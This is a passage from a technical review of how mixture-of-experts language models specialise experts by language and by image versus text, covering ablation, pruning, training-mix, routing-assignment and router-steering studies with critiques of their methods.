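Chen and colleagues take the small losses in the middle window as causal evidence that these layers are language-agnostic and that shared experts play the central role in them. But the paper also finds that exclusive experts are scarce there, so the ablation removes fewer of them. The paper shows the expert counts only in charts and doesn't adjust for the difference.

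The size of this effect depends on the number of experts removed and how often each is used. Suppose a language has six exclusive experts in each early layer and one in each middle layer, each active on 30% of the language's tokens. Removing them displaces 22.5% of the language's expert selections in each early layer and 3.75% in each middle layer. We would therefore expect a much smaller loss from the middle-layer ablation even if those experts mattered just as much. To compare depths fairly, researchers could block enough additional middle-layer experts to displace the same share of selections, starting with those closest to the exclusivity threshold.

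Chen and colleagues also block experts in only five of the 28 layers (8 to 35) that Bandarkar and colleagues count as the middle of Qwen3. The result does support the claim that the few exclusive experts in these five layers matter little. Even the loss of 6.8 points in Swahili doesn't seem to be specific to Swahili experts, since removing Bengali's experts from the same layers lowers the Swahili score by 7.2 points. Chen and colleagues didn't remove any shared experts, so the importance of those experts remains untested.

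The number of experts removed also complicates comparisons between languages. The early ablation may affect French little because other experts can replace the missing ones, or because few were removed. The number removed explains less in the late layers, where French and German lose the most consistency even though high-resource languages have remarkably few exclusive experts, according to Chen and colleagues.

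### Keeping only the experts a language needs

Engineers remove experts to reduce the memory a model needs. Their work also tests how few experts a model can keep and still handle a given language.

An early example is Koishekenov, Berard and Nikoulina (2022), in *Memory-efficient NLLB-200*. NLLB-200 is an encoder-decoder model that translates between 202 languages. It has 54.5 billion parameters and 12 mixture-of-experts layers, half in the encoder and half in the decoder, with 128 experts each and two active per token. For each language, they ranked the experts by

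$$\text{imp}(e) = \text{top}_1(e) \cdot \exp(\text{conf}(e))$$

where $\text{top}_1(e)$ is the share of tokens for which the router ranks expert $e$ first, and $\text{conf}(e)$ is the expert's average weight on those tokens. They then kept 216 of the 768 encoder experts according to the source language, and 72 of the 768 decoder experts according to the target language. This removes about 80% of all experts, and they didn't retrain the model afterwards.

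On 53 languages, the pruned model scored 36.61 on chrF++, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 36.81 for the full model. Keeping the same number of experts for every language instead lowered the score to 35.34, below the 35.81 of a much smaller dense model. Both pruned versions have 288 experts, so the difference must come from which experts remain. Each language can therefore do without most of the model's experts, but different languages need different ones. When only half the experts were removed, a single set served all languages without loss.

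The experts that Koishekenov and colleagues kept also varied with the target language. When they kept a quarter of all experts, the decoder sets for two translation directions with the same target language overlapped by 68% to 87% (Jaccard similarity), or by 55% to 70% if the target was English. For different target languages, the overlap was 13% to 39%, while about 14% would be expected for two random quarters. In the encoder, the sets for different source languages overlapped by 33% to 48%, which suggests that the encoder relies on shared experts more than the decoder does. Kudugunta and colleagues had found only slight preferences by target language in an earlier translation model, so the pruning results are stronger evidence for language-specific experts in this type of model.

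Researchers who prune current language models usually rank the experts by running a sample of text, called the calibration text, through the model. In *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) removed a quarter of the experts from four models. With English calibration, reading comprehension fell by a median of 1.7 points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. With Lithuanian calibration, most of the Lithuanian loss disappeared, and English comprehension was on average 2.5 points better than with English calibration. Both conditions removed the same number of experts, so the comparison is a well-controlled test of which experts Lithuanian needs. It also extends the evidence for necessity beyond the single model that Chen and colleagues studied.

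Routing in the last layers is a likely explanation. Just eight experts account for 55% to 72% of selections in those layers for Lithuanian, compared with 19% to 39% for English, and English calibration removes some of those eight. But pruning also affects other layers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the last ones.

Other pruning studies find smaller differences between languages. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that English calibration stays competitive in seven languages at moderate pruning rates, though performance falls faster once few experts remain. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) finds a significant difference between the damage in English and in other languages in only nine of 40 combinations of task and compressed model. Eight of those nine come from one task, where examples in other languages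 can fail because the opening is left untranslated, but English examples can't. Clearer evidence comes from a compressed version of Nvidia's Nemotron, which answers in the wrong language, similar to what happens to French when Qwen3 loses its late experts.

The amount of training text probably explains part of the disagreement. Rasymas and Kvedaras note that the studies in which English calibration transfers well mostly cover high-resource languages. A language with little training text has fewer experts that can take over when others are removed, and English calibration text provides no evidence that those experts should be kept.

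### Removing the vision-exclusive experts

Ge and colleagues ran ablations on three models, using eight tests of image understanding with 100 to 120 questions each. The table gives the average change in points over the five main tests. Each question counts for almost a point on its test, so small differences between rows may be noise.

| Experts removed | Qwen3-VL | Kimi-VL | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
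| Vision-exclusive, at all tokens | −0.8 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Random set of the same size, at all tokens | −2.4 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Dual-use, at image tokens only | −1.7 | −1.3 | −6.2 |
| Dual-use, at text tokens only | −34.8 | −1.3 | −10.2 |
| All routed experts, silenced at image tokens | −3.0 | −2.0 | −25.5 |
| All routed experts, silenced at text tokens | −45.0 | −37.2 | −37.0 |

Blocking all 727 vision-exclusive experts in Qwen3-VL lowers its score by less than one point. Silencing them has much the same effect, even though no other experts replace them. Yet the outputs of vision-exclusive experts are about as large, relative to their input, as those of other experts.

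Each random set contains as many experts as the vision-exclusive set but receives a different mix of image and text selections. The vision-exclusive experts receive 24.8% of image selections and 0.6% of text selections in the same prompts, while a random set of 727 other experts would receive roughly 10% and 13%. Removing a random set therefore disturbs text processing much more, which may be why it does more damage. This makes the comparison alone weak evidence about image processing. Stronger evidence is that the model loses almost no performance in absolute terms when a quarter of its image routing changes.

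A second comparison is between vision-exclusive and dual-use experts that receive nearly equal shares of image selections. Among the 16 experts selected most often for images in each layer of Qwen3-VL, 344 in total are vision-exclusive and 424 are dual-use. Removing the vision-exclusive group lowers the average score across all eight tests by 0.7 points, while removing the dual-use group lowers it by 31.5. On POPE, a test of whether the model can tell if an object is present, removing the dual-use group reduces accuracy from 92.5% to 54.2%, close to chance.

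In a scoped ablation, removing the 424 experts only at image tokens lowers the score over the eight tests by 1.0 point, while removing them only at text tokens lowers it by 30.0. The model also loses 22 points on ARC-Easy, a science test without images. The model needs these experts for language in general, so the loss on image questions is not evidence that they specialise in vision.

Heavy use by text can't fully explain why the 424 dual-use experts are important, because removing the 768 experts that text uses most leaves POPE at 90.8%. Perhaps the dual-use experts include super experts, which stay the same across kinds of text and might also be active on images. This is only a conjecture, and Ge and colleagues didn't run random controls for the dual-use ablation. Removing the dual-use experts at all tokens lowers Kimi-VL's performance by only 2.8 points over the five main tests, so the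 very large loss in Qwen3-VL may not be typical.

### Silencing every expert at image tokens

Surprisingly, silencing every routed expert at every image token lowers Qwen3-VL's average score by only 3.0 points. The model has no always-on experts, so only attention can then change the image tokens as they pass through all 48 layers. However, a separate vision encoder has already processed the image before its tokens reach these layers, and text tokens can still access the result through attention. Most of these questions apparently need little further processing at the image tokens.

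Reading text in images is the common exception. On TextVQA, which asks about signs, labels and other writing in photographs, the same ablation lowers the score by 11.7 points in Qwen3-VL, 16.7 in Kimi-VL and 55.0 in Gemma-4. The vision-exclusive experts seem dispensable even for this task, since removing them at image tokens changes the score by less than a point in each model. The ability to read text in images must therefore depend on other experts, or on having enough experts of any kind.

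Gemma-4 depends on its experts at image tokens for much more than reading. With those experts removed, it loses 18.3 points on POPE and 30.8 on MMVP, a test built from pairs of images that vision encoders tend to confuse, even though its always-on expert keeps running. Narrow routing alone doesn't explain these losses. When Ge and colleagues switch off Kimi-VL's balancing bias, it routes images almost as narrowly as Gemma-4 but loses only 3.8 points. They leave open why Gemma-4 loses so much more.

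One difference they don't test is the number of image tokens. Gemma-4 uses at most 280 tokens per image, compared with 1,280 in Qwen3-VL and 1,024 in Kimi-VL. Each Gemma-4 token may therefore contain more information that the later layers still have to unpack. Running Qwen3-VL with a limit of 280 image tokens would be a simple test of this.

### Why languages and images give different results

Removing early exclusive experts affects French and Spanish about as little as it affects vision. The two sets of results conflict only in the late layers, where several languages depend on their exclusive experts for output, and in the early layers for Bengali and Swahili.

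The need to produce output is the most plausible explanation for the results in the late layers. The three models that Ge and colleagues tested read images but never produce them, and their largest losses occur at text tokens, where they produce their answers. The decoder of NLLB-200 also fits this explanation, because the experts it needs depend strongly on the target language. Nobody has yet tested the explanation by direct comparison. The image-generating model of Tong and colleagues would make such a test possible, because it uses largely the same experts to describe images as to create them. If output makes experts necessary, removing these shared experts should harm image generation much more than image description.

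This can't explain the early losses in Bengali and Swahili, because the early experts seem to matter for reading the question. Images may depend less on these experts because they pass through an encoder before they reach the first router, while text arrives as raw tokens. If a tokeniser breaks Bengali or Swahili words into many pieces, the early layers have to recombine them, much as a vision encoder combines patches. Models without a separate vision encoder should then depend more on their early experts for images. Training data may also matter. Images supply most of the tokens in an image prompt, so many experts may have learned to process them, whereas few may have learned to process Swahili. Both explanations are conjectures, and both would also account for how well French and Spanish hold up.

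The tasks could exaggerate the difference. Ge and colleagues score most questions from the first token of the answer, while MGSM requires a long chain of reasoning. If removing experts added a 0.2% chance of a fatal error at each token, 0.2% of one-token answers would fail as a result, but so would about a third of 200-token answers. Ge and colleagues also check short written answers and the probability the model assigns to existing captions, and neither changes much without the vision-exclusive experts. They don't test long descriptions or extended reasoning about an image.

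The selection rules also differ, but this probably matters less. Chen and colleagues start from the 15 experts per layer that a language uses most, while many of the 727 vision-exclusive experts that Ge and colleagues removed receive only slightly more than an even share of image selections. However, removing the 344 vision-exclusive experts that are among the most used for images also lowers the score by less than a point, which suggests that the small drop isn't due to Ge and colleagues removing less important experts.

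A larger gap is that the Bengali and Swahili ablations have no random set to compare with. Ge and colleagues show that removing a random set of experts does at least as much damage as removing the vision-exclusive set. Scoped ablation would help here as well. Researchers could block Bengali's exclusive experts only while the model reads the question, or only while it writes the answer, and compare each result with blocking a random set that displaces the same share of Bengali selections. If the early experts matter for reading, blocking them during the question alone should reproduce most of the 31-point loss.

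## How training creates and changes specialisation

Ablation can show which experts a trained model depends on, but not why training produced that specialisation. To investigate the cause, researchers change part of the training process and record how routing changes. They have varied the languages in the training text, the balancing method and the restrictions on which experts the router can select, though often more than one of these at a time.

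### More text in Hebrew and Japanese

In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues studied what happens when a model that has seen little Hebrew is trained on much more of it. They used two similarly sized base models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano. Nemotron has experts in only 23 of its 52 layers, and each of those layers has one always-on expert and 128 routed experts. Using parallel Hebrew and English text, including TED talks, they calculated the entropy of each language's total use of each layer's 128 routed experts.

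Using all 128 experts evenly would give an entropy of 7 bits. In most of Qwen3's layers, Hebrew and English both have about 5.0 to 5.5 bits, equivalent to using only 32 to 45 experts evenly. In the last layers of both models, the entropy for Hebrew drops sharply, to well below that for English. Japanese, which was tested only on Qwen3, shows a similar drop. So the last layers send most Hebrew and Japanese tokens to a few experts.

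Bar Joseph and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, continual pre-training, trains a finished base model further on a large new body of text, here about 60% Hebrew and 40% English. The second, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on example prompts and answers. For Japanese, they used two versions of Qwen3 that other developers had already trained, Swallow (continual pre-training) and Shisa (fine-tuning only).

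| Language | Model | Further training | Crowding in the last layers | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | Qwen3 | Continual pre-training | Reduced | 61.9 → 62.7 |
| Hebrew | Nemotron | Continual pre-training | Largely gone | 65.6 → 68.0 |
| Hebrew | Nemotron | Fine-tuning | Largely gone | 64.4 → 65.6 |
| Japanese | Qwen3 (Swallow) | Continual pre-training | Largely gone | 59.8 → 61.5 |
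| Japanese | Qwen3 (Shisa) | Fine-tuning | Unchanged | 75.9 → 76.4 |

The rows use different benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a row. Bar Joseph and colleagues conclude that continual pre-training corrects the crowding more reliably than fine-tuning. In Nemotron, however, both methods worked, although continual pre-training spread Hebrew over more experts. The evidence against fine-tuning therefore comes mainly from Shisa. Shisa and Swallow come from different developers, who used different data, so the amount of Japanese text may matter more than the training method. Training one copy of a model with each method on the same text would isolate the effect of the method.

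They also report that Qwen3's shared experts rose from 56 to 87 of 128 after the Hebrew training. This count is hard to interpret because an expert counts as Hebrew-specific even if its average weight is only 22% higher on Hebrew than on English. A bigger problem is that they average the results for each expert number over all layers, although experts with the same number in different layers are unrelated. Their layer-by-layer comparison of Hebrew and English is better evidence. In Nemotron, the average cosine similarity between the two languages' expert use, where 1 means identical proportions, rose from 0.82 to 0.96 with continual pre-training and to 0.93 with fine-tuning.

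### Is a shortage of text the cause?

Bar Joseph and colleagues attribute the crowding to a shortage of training text, partly because it appears in two unrelated languages, Hebrew and Japanese. But Chen and colleagues class Japanese as high-resource, and in their data its tokens are spread almost as widely over Qwen3's experts as English and Chinese tokens are. If Hebrew and Japanese show the same crowding despite different amounts of training text, a shortage can't be the whole explanation. Chinese would be a useful test, because Qwen3 was trained on a great deal of it. If Chinese tokens also crowded together, the cause would probably be that English dominates the training text, not that a particular language is scarce.

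The benchmark scores are also weaker evidence about routing than the averages suggest. Nemotron's average rose by about 2.4 points after continual pre-training, almost entirely because its score on an Israeli trivia quiz, one of six tasks, rose from 58.1% to 72.1%. More Hebrew text would teach a model such facts whatever happened to its routing. Qwen3 improved on three tasks and got worse on three, including the trivia quiz.

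After fine-tuning, Nemotron improved from 60% to 72% on Hebrew mathematics problems but fell from 70% to 52% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Bar Joseph and colleagues attribute such uneven results to crowding that fine-tuning failed to correct. Their entropy results contradict this explanation, because fine-tuning did correct the crowding in Nemotron.

The load-balancing loss also seems to have caused much of the change in routing. They tried three strengths for this loss during the Hebrew training. At 0.02, a common default, the training loss spiked early and recovered slowly. At 0.002, training was smooth, so they used this value for their main runs. With no balancing loss, routing stayed much closer to that of the original model, so the new text alone did little to spread Hebrew over more experts. Comparing Hebrew benchmark scores between the runs at 0 and 0.002 would show whether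 the spreading itself helps.

### Teaching an English model new languages

Khandelwal and colleagues made a larger change to the mix of languages. They took OLMoE, which had been trained on about 5 trillion mostly English tokens, and trained it on 35 billion more, sampling documents evenly from English, Arabic, Czech, Finnish, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They kept the balancing loss at 0.01 throughout.

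Before this training, OLMoE routed English differently from every other language in its final layers, while the other languages used mostly the same experts. After training on balanced data, the other languages spread over more experts, though English still stood out at the end. Divergence between languages rose mainly in the final layers, stayed roughly stable in the middle layers and fell slightly in the first layer. Khandelwal and colleagues had instead expected balanced data to make routing more language-specific.

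*Towards Democratizing LLMs*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, also started from OLMoE and gave it multilingual text. It reports that early layers were general-purpose and later ones specialised strongly by language. Low-resource languages tended to reuse the experts of related high-resource languages, especially when they shared a script or were tokenised similarly. Because both studies used OLMoE, their agreement doesn't show that other models would develop the same way.

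Neither study finds the high divergence in early layers that forms the left arm of the U-shaped profile. In Khandelwal and colleagues' results, divergence is lowest in the first layer. Their training can't have removed the left arm, because the first layer's divergence fell only slightly. OLMoE's design isn't a good explanation either, since Bandarkar and colleagues found a U-shaped curve in OLMoE for French and Chinese.

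The measurement method is a more likely reason. Khandelwal and colleagues didn't normalise for entropy, which lowers their values in the early layers. They also used different documents for each language instead of parallel text. The differences in content could raise the values in the middle layers, where subject matter affects routing most, and hide a dip there. Finally, only 6 of the 21 pairs among the seven training languages include English, the language that OLMoE routes most differently. Measuring the same OLMoE checkpoint both ways would show how much these choices matter.

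Where routing differs between languages also depends on the model. Bar Joseph and colleagues used parallel text and the same measure for both of their models. Qwen3 routes Hebrew and English less similarly in its earliest layers than in its middle layers, both before and after the Hebrew training. For Nemotron, they report only the difference in the last layers.

Khandelwal and colleagues' model also learned the grammar of its new languages much better than it learned to understand them. On MultiBLiMP, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one, its Finnish score rose from 75.3% to 96.3%. On the reading test Belebele, where guessing gives 25%, its Finnish score rose only from 31.6% to 32.8%, and its English score fell from 59.0% to 39.0%. In Bandarkar and colleagues' results, the dip in the middle layers appears only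 for languages that a model handles reasonably well, so weak comprehension may be another reason why the dip is missing in Khandelwal and colleagues' model.

### Training only the experts a related language uses

Khandelwal and colleagues then tested whether they could use routing to choose which experts to train for a new language. They adapted the model separately to six languages, with about 300 million tokens each. For Estonian, they chose the experts in the last two layers that Finnish text activates at least one percentage point more often than text in any other training language. The methods that trained only part of the model all kept the attention weights and the other experts frozen.

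| Part of the model trained | Average on MultiBLiMP |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 76.9% |
| Random experts, same number as in the next row | 73.8% |
| Experts specific to the related language | 78.7% |
| The same ranking, extended to 20 experts per layer | 77.7% |
| Language-specific experts plus the five most used per layer | 83.6% |
| All experts in the last two layers | 84.6% |
| The whole model | 89.7% |

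Training experts chosen by language works clearly better than training randomly chosen ones, but much of the difference is because training random experts made the model worse than not training it at all. Training the language-specific experts alone added less than two points. Also training the five most used experts in each layer added almost five more, which Khandelwal and colleagues take as evidence that both kinds matter. However, they didn't train the most used experts alone, so the language-specific ones may contribute little to the combination. Training heavily used experts also affects more tokens, which could explain the gain even if shared experts have no special role in transfer between languages.

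The same experiment shows that closely related languages depend on the same weights. With 800 million tokens per language, training the whole model on Estonian lowered its Finnish score on MultiBLiMP from 96.3% to 86.1%. In five of the six cases, the related language lost more than any other. Training only the selected experts mostly prevented these losses, but training them on Marathi lowered Russian from 96.0% to 71.1% and Czech from 94.0% to 74.4%, while Hindi, the related language, lost less than two points. One possible reason is that the five most used experts in each layer served all these languages, and training on Marathi changed them too much.

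### Switching off Kimi-VL's balancing bias

Balancing also affects how models separate images from text. Kimi-VL keeps its balancing bias after training and adds it to the experts' scores whenever the model runs. When Ge and colleagues switched the bias off, the number of vision-exclusive experts fell from 144 to 53, of which 40 had been in the original set. The eight experts selected most often for images in each layer received 54% of image selections, up from 27%. Accuracy changed by at most 5 points on any test, which is within the noise for 120 questions. Removing the 53 vision-exclusive experts also made almost no difference.

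The balancing bias is the same for image and text tokens, but it can still send them to different experts. Suppose two experts compete for the last place in a token's selection. The router scores them 0.50 and 0.48 for image tokens, and 0.60 and 0.30 for text tokens. If the bias adds 0.05 to the second expert's score, the image tokens switch to it and the text tokens don't. The second expert then looks like a vision expert, although the first scores higher for both kinds of token before the bias is added. Ge and colleagues similarly suggest that, because image tokens are so numerous, the easiest way to keep every expert in use is to spread them over experts that text doesn't need.

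Part of the drop may come from the minimum-use condition in their definition, which in Kimi-VL is 1/64 (1.56%) of a layer's image selections. The 56 experts outside the top eight each receive 1.30% on average with the bias on, but only 0.82% with it off. Some experts may have lost the label because they process fewer images, not because they process relatively more text.

The test also changed a finished model, whose router and experts had already been trained with the bias. It shows that the bias determines which experts count as vision-exclusive in that model, but a model trained without the bias might still have separated images from text in some other way.

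### Training a vision model on text alone

Ge and colleagues also changed balancing during training. They continued training Qwen3-VL on text-only dialogues for 1,200 steps (about 20 million tokens) and checked whether the routers would start sending text to the vision-exclusive experts. They trained the routers and a small set of added weights in every expert. If routing were uniform, 11.8% of text selections would go to the vision-exclusive experts. The last column gives the prediction error on new text, where lower is better.

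| Balancing during text-only training | Text selections on vision-exclusive experts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.7% | 1.157 |
| None | 3.1% | 0.874 |
| Loss term, strength 0.01 | 3.6% | 0.874 |
| Loss term, strength 0.1 | 4.5% | 0.876 |
| Bias, step size 0.001 | 11.3% | 0.936 |
| Bias, step size 0.02 | 9.9% | 0.934 |

Without balancing, little text moved into these experts, even though they were processing no images. The bias moved text into them, but the model then predicted text slightly worse. In a further run with the loss term at 0.01, Ge and colleagues froze the added weights in the vision-exclusive experts. Just as much text moved into them, so the change came from the router, not from the experts learning to handle text.

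The bias also raised the share of image selections that went to the vision-exclusive experts from 27% to 59%, yet accuracy on each of four image tests fell by at most three questions out of 40. Ge and colleagues then trained every version on image captions for 400 steps. Afterwards, all but one were within two questions of a model that had skipped the text-only stage. The exception, which kept a strong bias during this stage, was three questions behind on TextVQA. With only 40 questions per test, a lasting loss of a few points could easily go unnoticed. The text-only training was also very short compared with pre-training, so these experts might become more useful for text with longer training.

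These results weaken the case for treating evenly distributed routing as a sign that a model handles a language well. Balancing spread text across more of Qwen3-VL's experts without improving the model's predictions, and the balancing loss may have done the same for Hebrew. The cases differ because the experts that Hebrew rarely used may have been more useful for text than experts that mostly processed images. But we still can't conclude from an increase in routing entropy alone that a model has become better at Hebrew.

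### Assigning experts to images or text

Developers can also reserve experts for one modality or reward the router for sending different modalities to different experts. *Soft Modality-Guided Expert Specialization in MoE-VLMs* (Bo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on four text models: DeepSeekMoE, OLMoE, Moonlight and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Every method used the same vision encoder, image data and training procedure. The table gives average changes relative to ordinary learned routing, over ten tests with images and six with text only.

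| Routing | Tests with images | Text-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every expert reserved for one modality | −4.4% | −22.2% |
| Some experts reserved, others open to both | −3.1% | −17.4% |
| No reserved experts, but a loss term that pushes image and text routing apart | −1.0% | −15.1% |
| Soft guidance | +0.9% | +4.2% |

Fixed assignment did worst, but the comparison puts it at a disadvantage because the models had learned to use all their experts for text before Bo and colleagues added images. Reserving experts for images takes them away from text, much as pruning would. In DeepSeekMoE, text-only scores fell by 26.2% with half the experts reserved for images and by 14.5% with a quarter reserved. A model trained with fixed assignment from the start wouldn't lose experts it had already learned to use.

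Soft guidance starts from the observation that tokens mix as they pass through the layers. A text token that attends to an image picks up visual information, so a fixed label describes it less and less well. One version of the method gives each token a text score $M$, which starts at 1 for text and 0 for images, and updates it in every layer:

$$M' = \frac{\|a\|\,\tilde{M} + \|x\|\,M}{\|a\| + \|x\|}$$

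Here $x$ is the token's hidden state, $a$ is what attention adds to it, and $\tilde{M}$ is the average score of the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. If a text token attends only to image tokens and $\|x\|$ is three times $\|a\|$, its score falls from 1 to 0.75.

The method also sorts the experts in each layer by how strongly they favour text and divides them into eight groups. A term in the training loss then rewards a high mutual information between modality $m$ and group $k$:

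$$I = \sum_m \sum_k P(m,k)\,\log \frac{P(m,k)}{P(m)\,P(k)}$$

$P(m,k)$ is the share of routing weight that goes from modality $m$ to group $k$. With two groups and equal amounts of text and images, $I$ is 0 if both modalities use both groups equally and 1 bit if they use separate groups. If each modality sends 90% of its weight to its own group and 10% to the other, $I$ is about 0.53 bits. The term has a small weight in the loss, so the router can mix modalities where that helps prediction.

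Separating experts more by modality doesn't always improve results. Bo and colleagues measure separation on a scale from 0, where every expert serves both modalities equally, to 1, where each serves only one. In DeepSeekMoE, ordinary routing scores 0.18. Soft guidance raises this to 0.49 and improves the overall result by 3.5%. Fixed labels in the same loss term raise it to 0.90, but the overall result falls by 0.3%.

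About half of the gain in DeepSeekMoE comes from a change in balancing. With the eight groups but no reward for separating modalities, the overall result improves by 1.7% and separation rises to 0.42. In this version, the balancing loss evens out use within each group but no longer across groups. Looser balancing therefore increased separation here, while in Kimi-VL it reduced the number of vision-exclusive experts. The measures may explain part of this conflict, because Bo and colleagues' scale counts every expert equally, however few tokens it receives. Bo and colleagues also changed balancing during training, whereas Ge and colleagues changed it in a finished model.

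The average gain on text-only tests calls for some caution because it averages relative changes, so an extra point counts for more on tests with low scores. DeepSeekMoE solves only 10.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, so one extra percentage point there counts as a gain of nearly 10%. The average gain also varies by model. With the attention-based score, it is 6.2% for DeepSeekMoE and 6.7% for OLMoE but only 0.1% for Qwen3. All four models started as text models, so an improvement may mean that they lost less of their language ability while learning to process images, not that they got better at language.

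Separating experts by modality also lets developers place experts for the same modality together when a model runs on several processors, which reduces the data that the processors have to exchange. Bo and colleagues report 56% less of this traffic and 12% higher throughput.

### Assigning experts to languages

For languages, too, strict assignment does worse than letting the router share experts. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Democratizing Medical LLMs for 50 Languages*, turned Qwen2-0.5B, a small dense model, into mixture-of-experts models and trained them on medical text in 12 languages. Each layer has 12 experts, one per language, and runs two for each token. Their hybrid method always runs the expert for the token's language and lets the router choose the other. The strict version runs only the language's expert and an always-on expert. All three mixture-of-experts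 models in the comparison have 0.81 billion active parameters out of 3.95 billion.

| Model | Accuracy, 12 training languages | Accuracy, 38 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Original dense model, before medical training | 29.7% | 31.5% |
| Same dense model, after training | 37.8% | 24.6% |
| Strict assignment by language | 30.9% | 26.1% |
| Learned routing | 39.7% | 29.9% |
| Hybrid | 40.0% | 32.0% |

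The 30.9% figure for strict assignment may be too low, because the scores for the 12 individual languages average 33.3%. Even at 33.3%, strict assignment is well behind the other two methods. In the training languages, the hybrid is only slightly better than learned routing overall, and it scores 3.5 points lower in Hindi. Its 2.1-point gain in the other languages is more interesting, although the test questions in those languages are machine translations.

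In the hybrid model, routing is similar across languages in the early layers and diverges in the later ones, a pattern Zheng, Wang and colleagues call "Spread Out in the End". Every layer must use the token's own language expert, so this pattern can appear only in the router's choice of the other expert. They then restricted experts to the last one, two, three or four layers, kept the rest of the model dense, and found that two layers worked best. This supports placing experts in late layers, but they didn't test experts only in the first layers, so the result doesn't show that early ones would be less useful. To cover 50 languages without 50 experts per layer, they assigned one expert to each of seven language families.

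*Mixture of Languages* (Janeiro, Alastruey and colleagues, 2025) also divides a model by groups of related languages, but without a router. The model is an encoder, which represents text rather than generating it. It has 24 layers and covers 30 languages in five groups. Each group has its own version of the first six and last six layers, and all languages share the middle 12. This design builds in the U-shaped profile from the start.

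How languages are grouped matters more than the extra parameters. A dense model with the same number of active parameters averaged 52.65 over three kinds of test. Dividing the languages into five random groups nearly doubled the total parameters but raised the average only to 52.80. Grouping by language family gave 53.32, and the best grouping, based on how similarly another model represents translated sentences, gave 53.58. Separate layers for each of the 30 languages gave 53.86 but needed five times as many parameters as the grouped models. Putting a language in the wrong group can also lower its score. When Janeiro and colleagues swapped the groups of Danish and Hebrew, Danish fell from 45.9% to 43.7% on a classification test, below the 44.7% it reached when all languages shared every layer.

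Grouping by shared tokens scored 52.84, hardly better than random grouping, and 53.01 with the groups adjusted to similar sizes. Yet shared tokens were the best predictor of similar routing in Khandelwal and colleagues' model. The differences between groupings are small and the two models differ in kind, but the results suggest that languages with similar routing aren't necessarily the ones that gain most from sharing weights.

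## Steering the router, and what it shows about transfer between languages

A model that learned most of its mathematics from English text can still solve some problems in Swahili. One hypothesis about this cross-lingual transfer is that a language benefits more from abilities learned in English when more of its tokens go to the same middle-layer experts as English tokens. If so, a model should perform better in languages that it routes more like English, and sending another language's tokens to the experts that English uses should improve performance in that language. Researchers have tested the first prediction with correlations and the second by steering, which changes the router's scores while the model runs.

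### Routing like English and reading well

Bandarkar and colleagues compared how far each language's routing diverged from English with the model's accuracy in that language on Belebele, a reading comprehension test. In every middle layer of OLMoE, the correlation was between −0.95 and −0.80, so the model tended to be more accurate in languages it routed more like English. The correlation was weakest in GPT-OSS-20B, at −0.60 to −0.40, with Qwen3 and Phi-3.5-MoE in between.

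With only twelve languages, the 95% interval around a correlation of −0.5 runs from about −0.83 to +0.10, so the relationship in GPT-OSS could be due to chance. The OLMoE correlation is too strong to be due to chance, but OLMoE handles only French and Chinese reasonably well, and these two languages may account for much of it.

The amount of training data could produce the same pattern without any effect of routing on accuracy. More French text improves a model's French, and it also gives the routers more chances to learn to treat French like English. Suppose the amount of text has a correlation of 0.8 with accuracy and −0.8 with divergence. If nothing else connects the two, their correlation is

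$$r = 0.8 \times (-0.8) = -0.64$$

which is already stronger than anything in GPT-OSS. A correlation of −0.9 would require both links to be about 0.95.

Relatedness is another possible cause. French shares an alphabet and many words with English, which could make it easier for the model and also make its routing more similar to that of English. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it explains only a small part of the pattern, because measuring divergence from Chinese or French gives similar results. This is a good argument against relatedness, since Chinese is unrelated to the other languages in the set. It doesn't rule out the amount of training data as a cause, because Chinese and French also have plenty of training text.

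Comprehension could also influence routing. If a model understands a Bengali sentence and represents it much like the English version, it will automatically route the two similarly. Steering can help separate these explanations because it changes which experts run without retraining the model, so a gain can't come from new knowledge, as it could when developers trained models on more Hebrew.

### How to boost the experts for a task

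Bandarkar and colleagues first look for the experts that a model uses for a task in English. They compare expert activity on GSM8K problems or English medical instructions with activity on general English text from FLORES, and apply their usual threshold to the difference.

They then change the scores of the selected experts in the middle layers whenever the model processes a test question in any language. To the score $g_k$ of each selected expert $k$, the soft version adds a multiple $\lambda$ of the standard deviation $s(g)$ of all the scores in the layer:

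$$g_k' = g_k + \lambda \, s(g)$$

The hard version raises the score to the highest in the layer, plus a tiny random number $\varepsilon$ to break ties:

$$g_k' = \max_j g_j + \varepsilon$$

In the earlier example, the router selects the top two of four experts, whose scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The standard deviation is about 1.12, so soft steering with $\lambda = 0.5$ adds 0.56 to the target expert's score. If the target is the second expert, its weight rises from 0.27 to 0.39. If the target is the third, its new score of 0.56 is still below 1, so the selected experts and their weights stay the same. Hard steering would raise the third expert's score to 2, so it would replace the second expert and have the same weight as the first. Soft steering therefore helps only experts that the router already ranks fairly high, while hard steering can force the router to use an expert it would not have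 selected.

Bandarkar and colleagues first tried suppressing experts instead of boosting them. Suppressing many multilingual experts in the middle layers, and task experts in the early and late layers, did little harm. Performance dropped sharply when they instead suppressed task experts in the middle layers and multilingual experts in the early and late layers. Suppression never improved performance, but these results suggest that the model depends on the task experts in its middle layers.

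### Gains and losses by language

The next table shows the results of boosting. The mathematics test is MGSM, with 250 problems per language. The 420 medical questions per language come from Global-MMLU, a multilingual multiple-choice test.

| Test | Model | Experts boosted | Method | English | Average of other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3 | 22 | Soft | 95.2% → 94.8% | 76.4% → 78.0% |
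| Mathematics | Phi-3.5-MoE | 12 | Soft | 88.0% → 85.6% | 57.5% → 58.9% |
| Mathematics | GPT-OSS | 9 | Hard | 89.6% → 89.2% | 68.9% → 71.5% |
| Medicine | Qwen3 | 23 | Hard | 82.4% → 83.1% | 68.2% → 69.1% |
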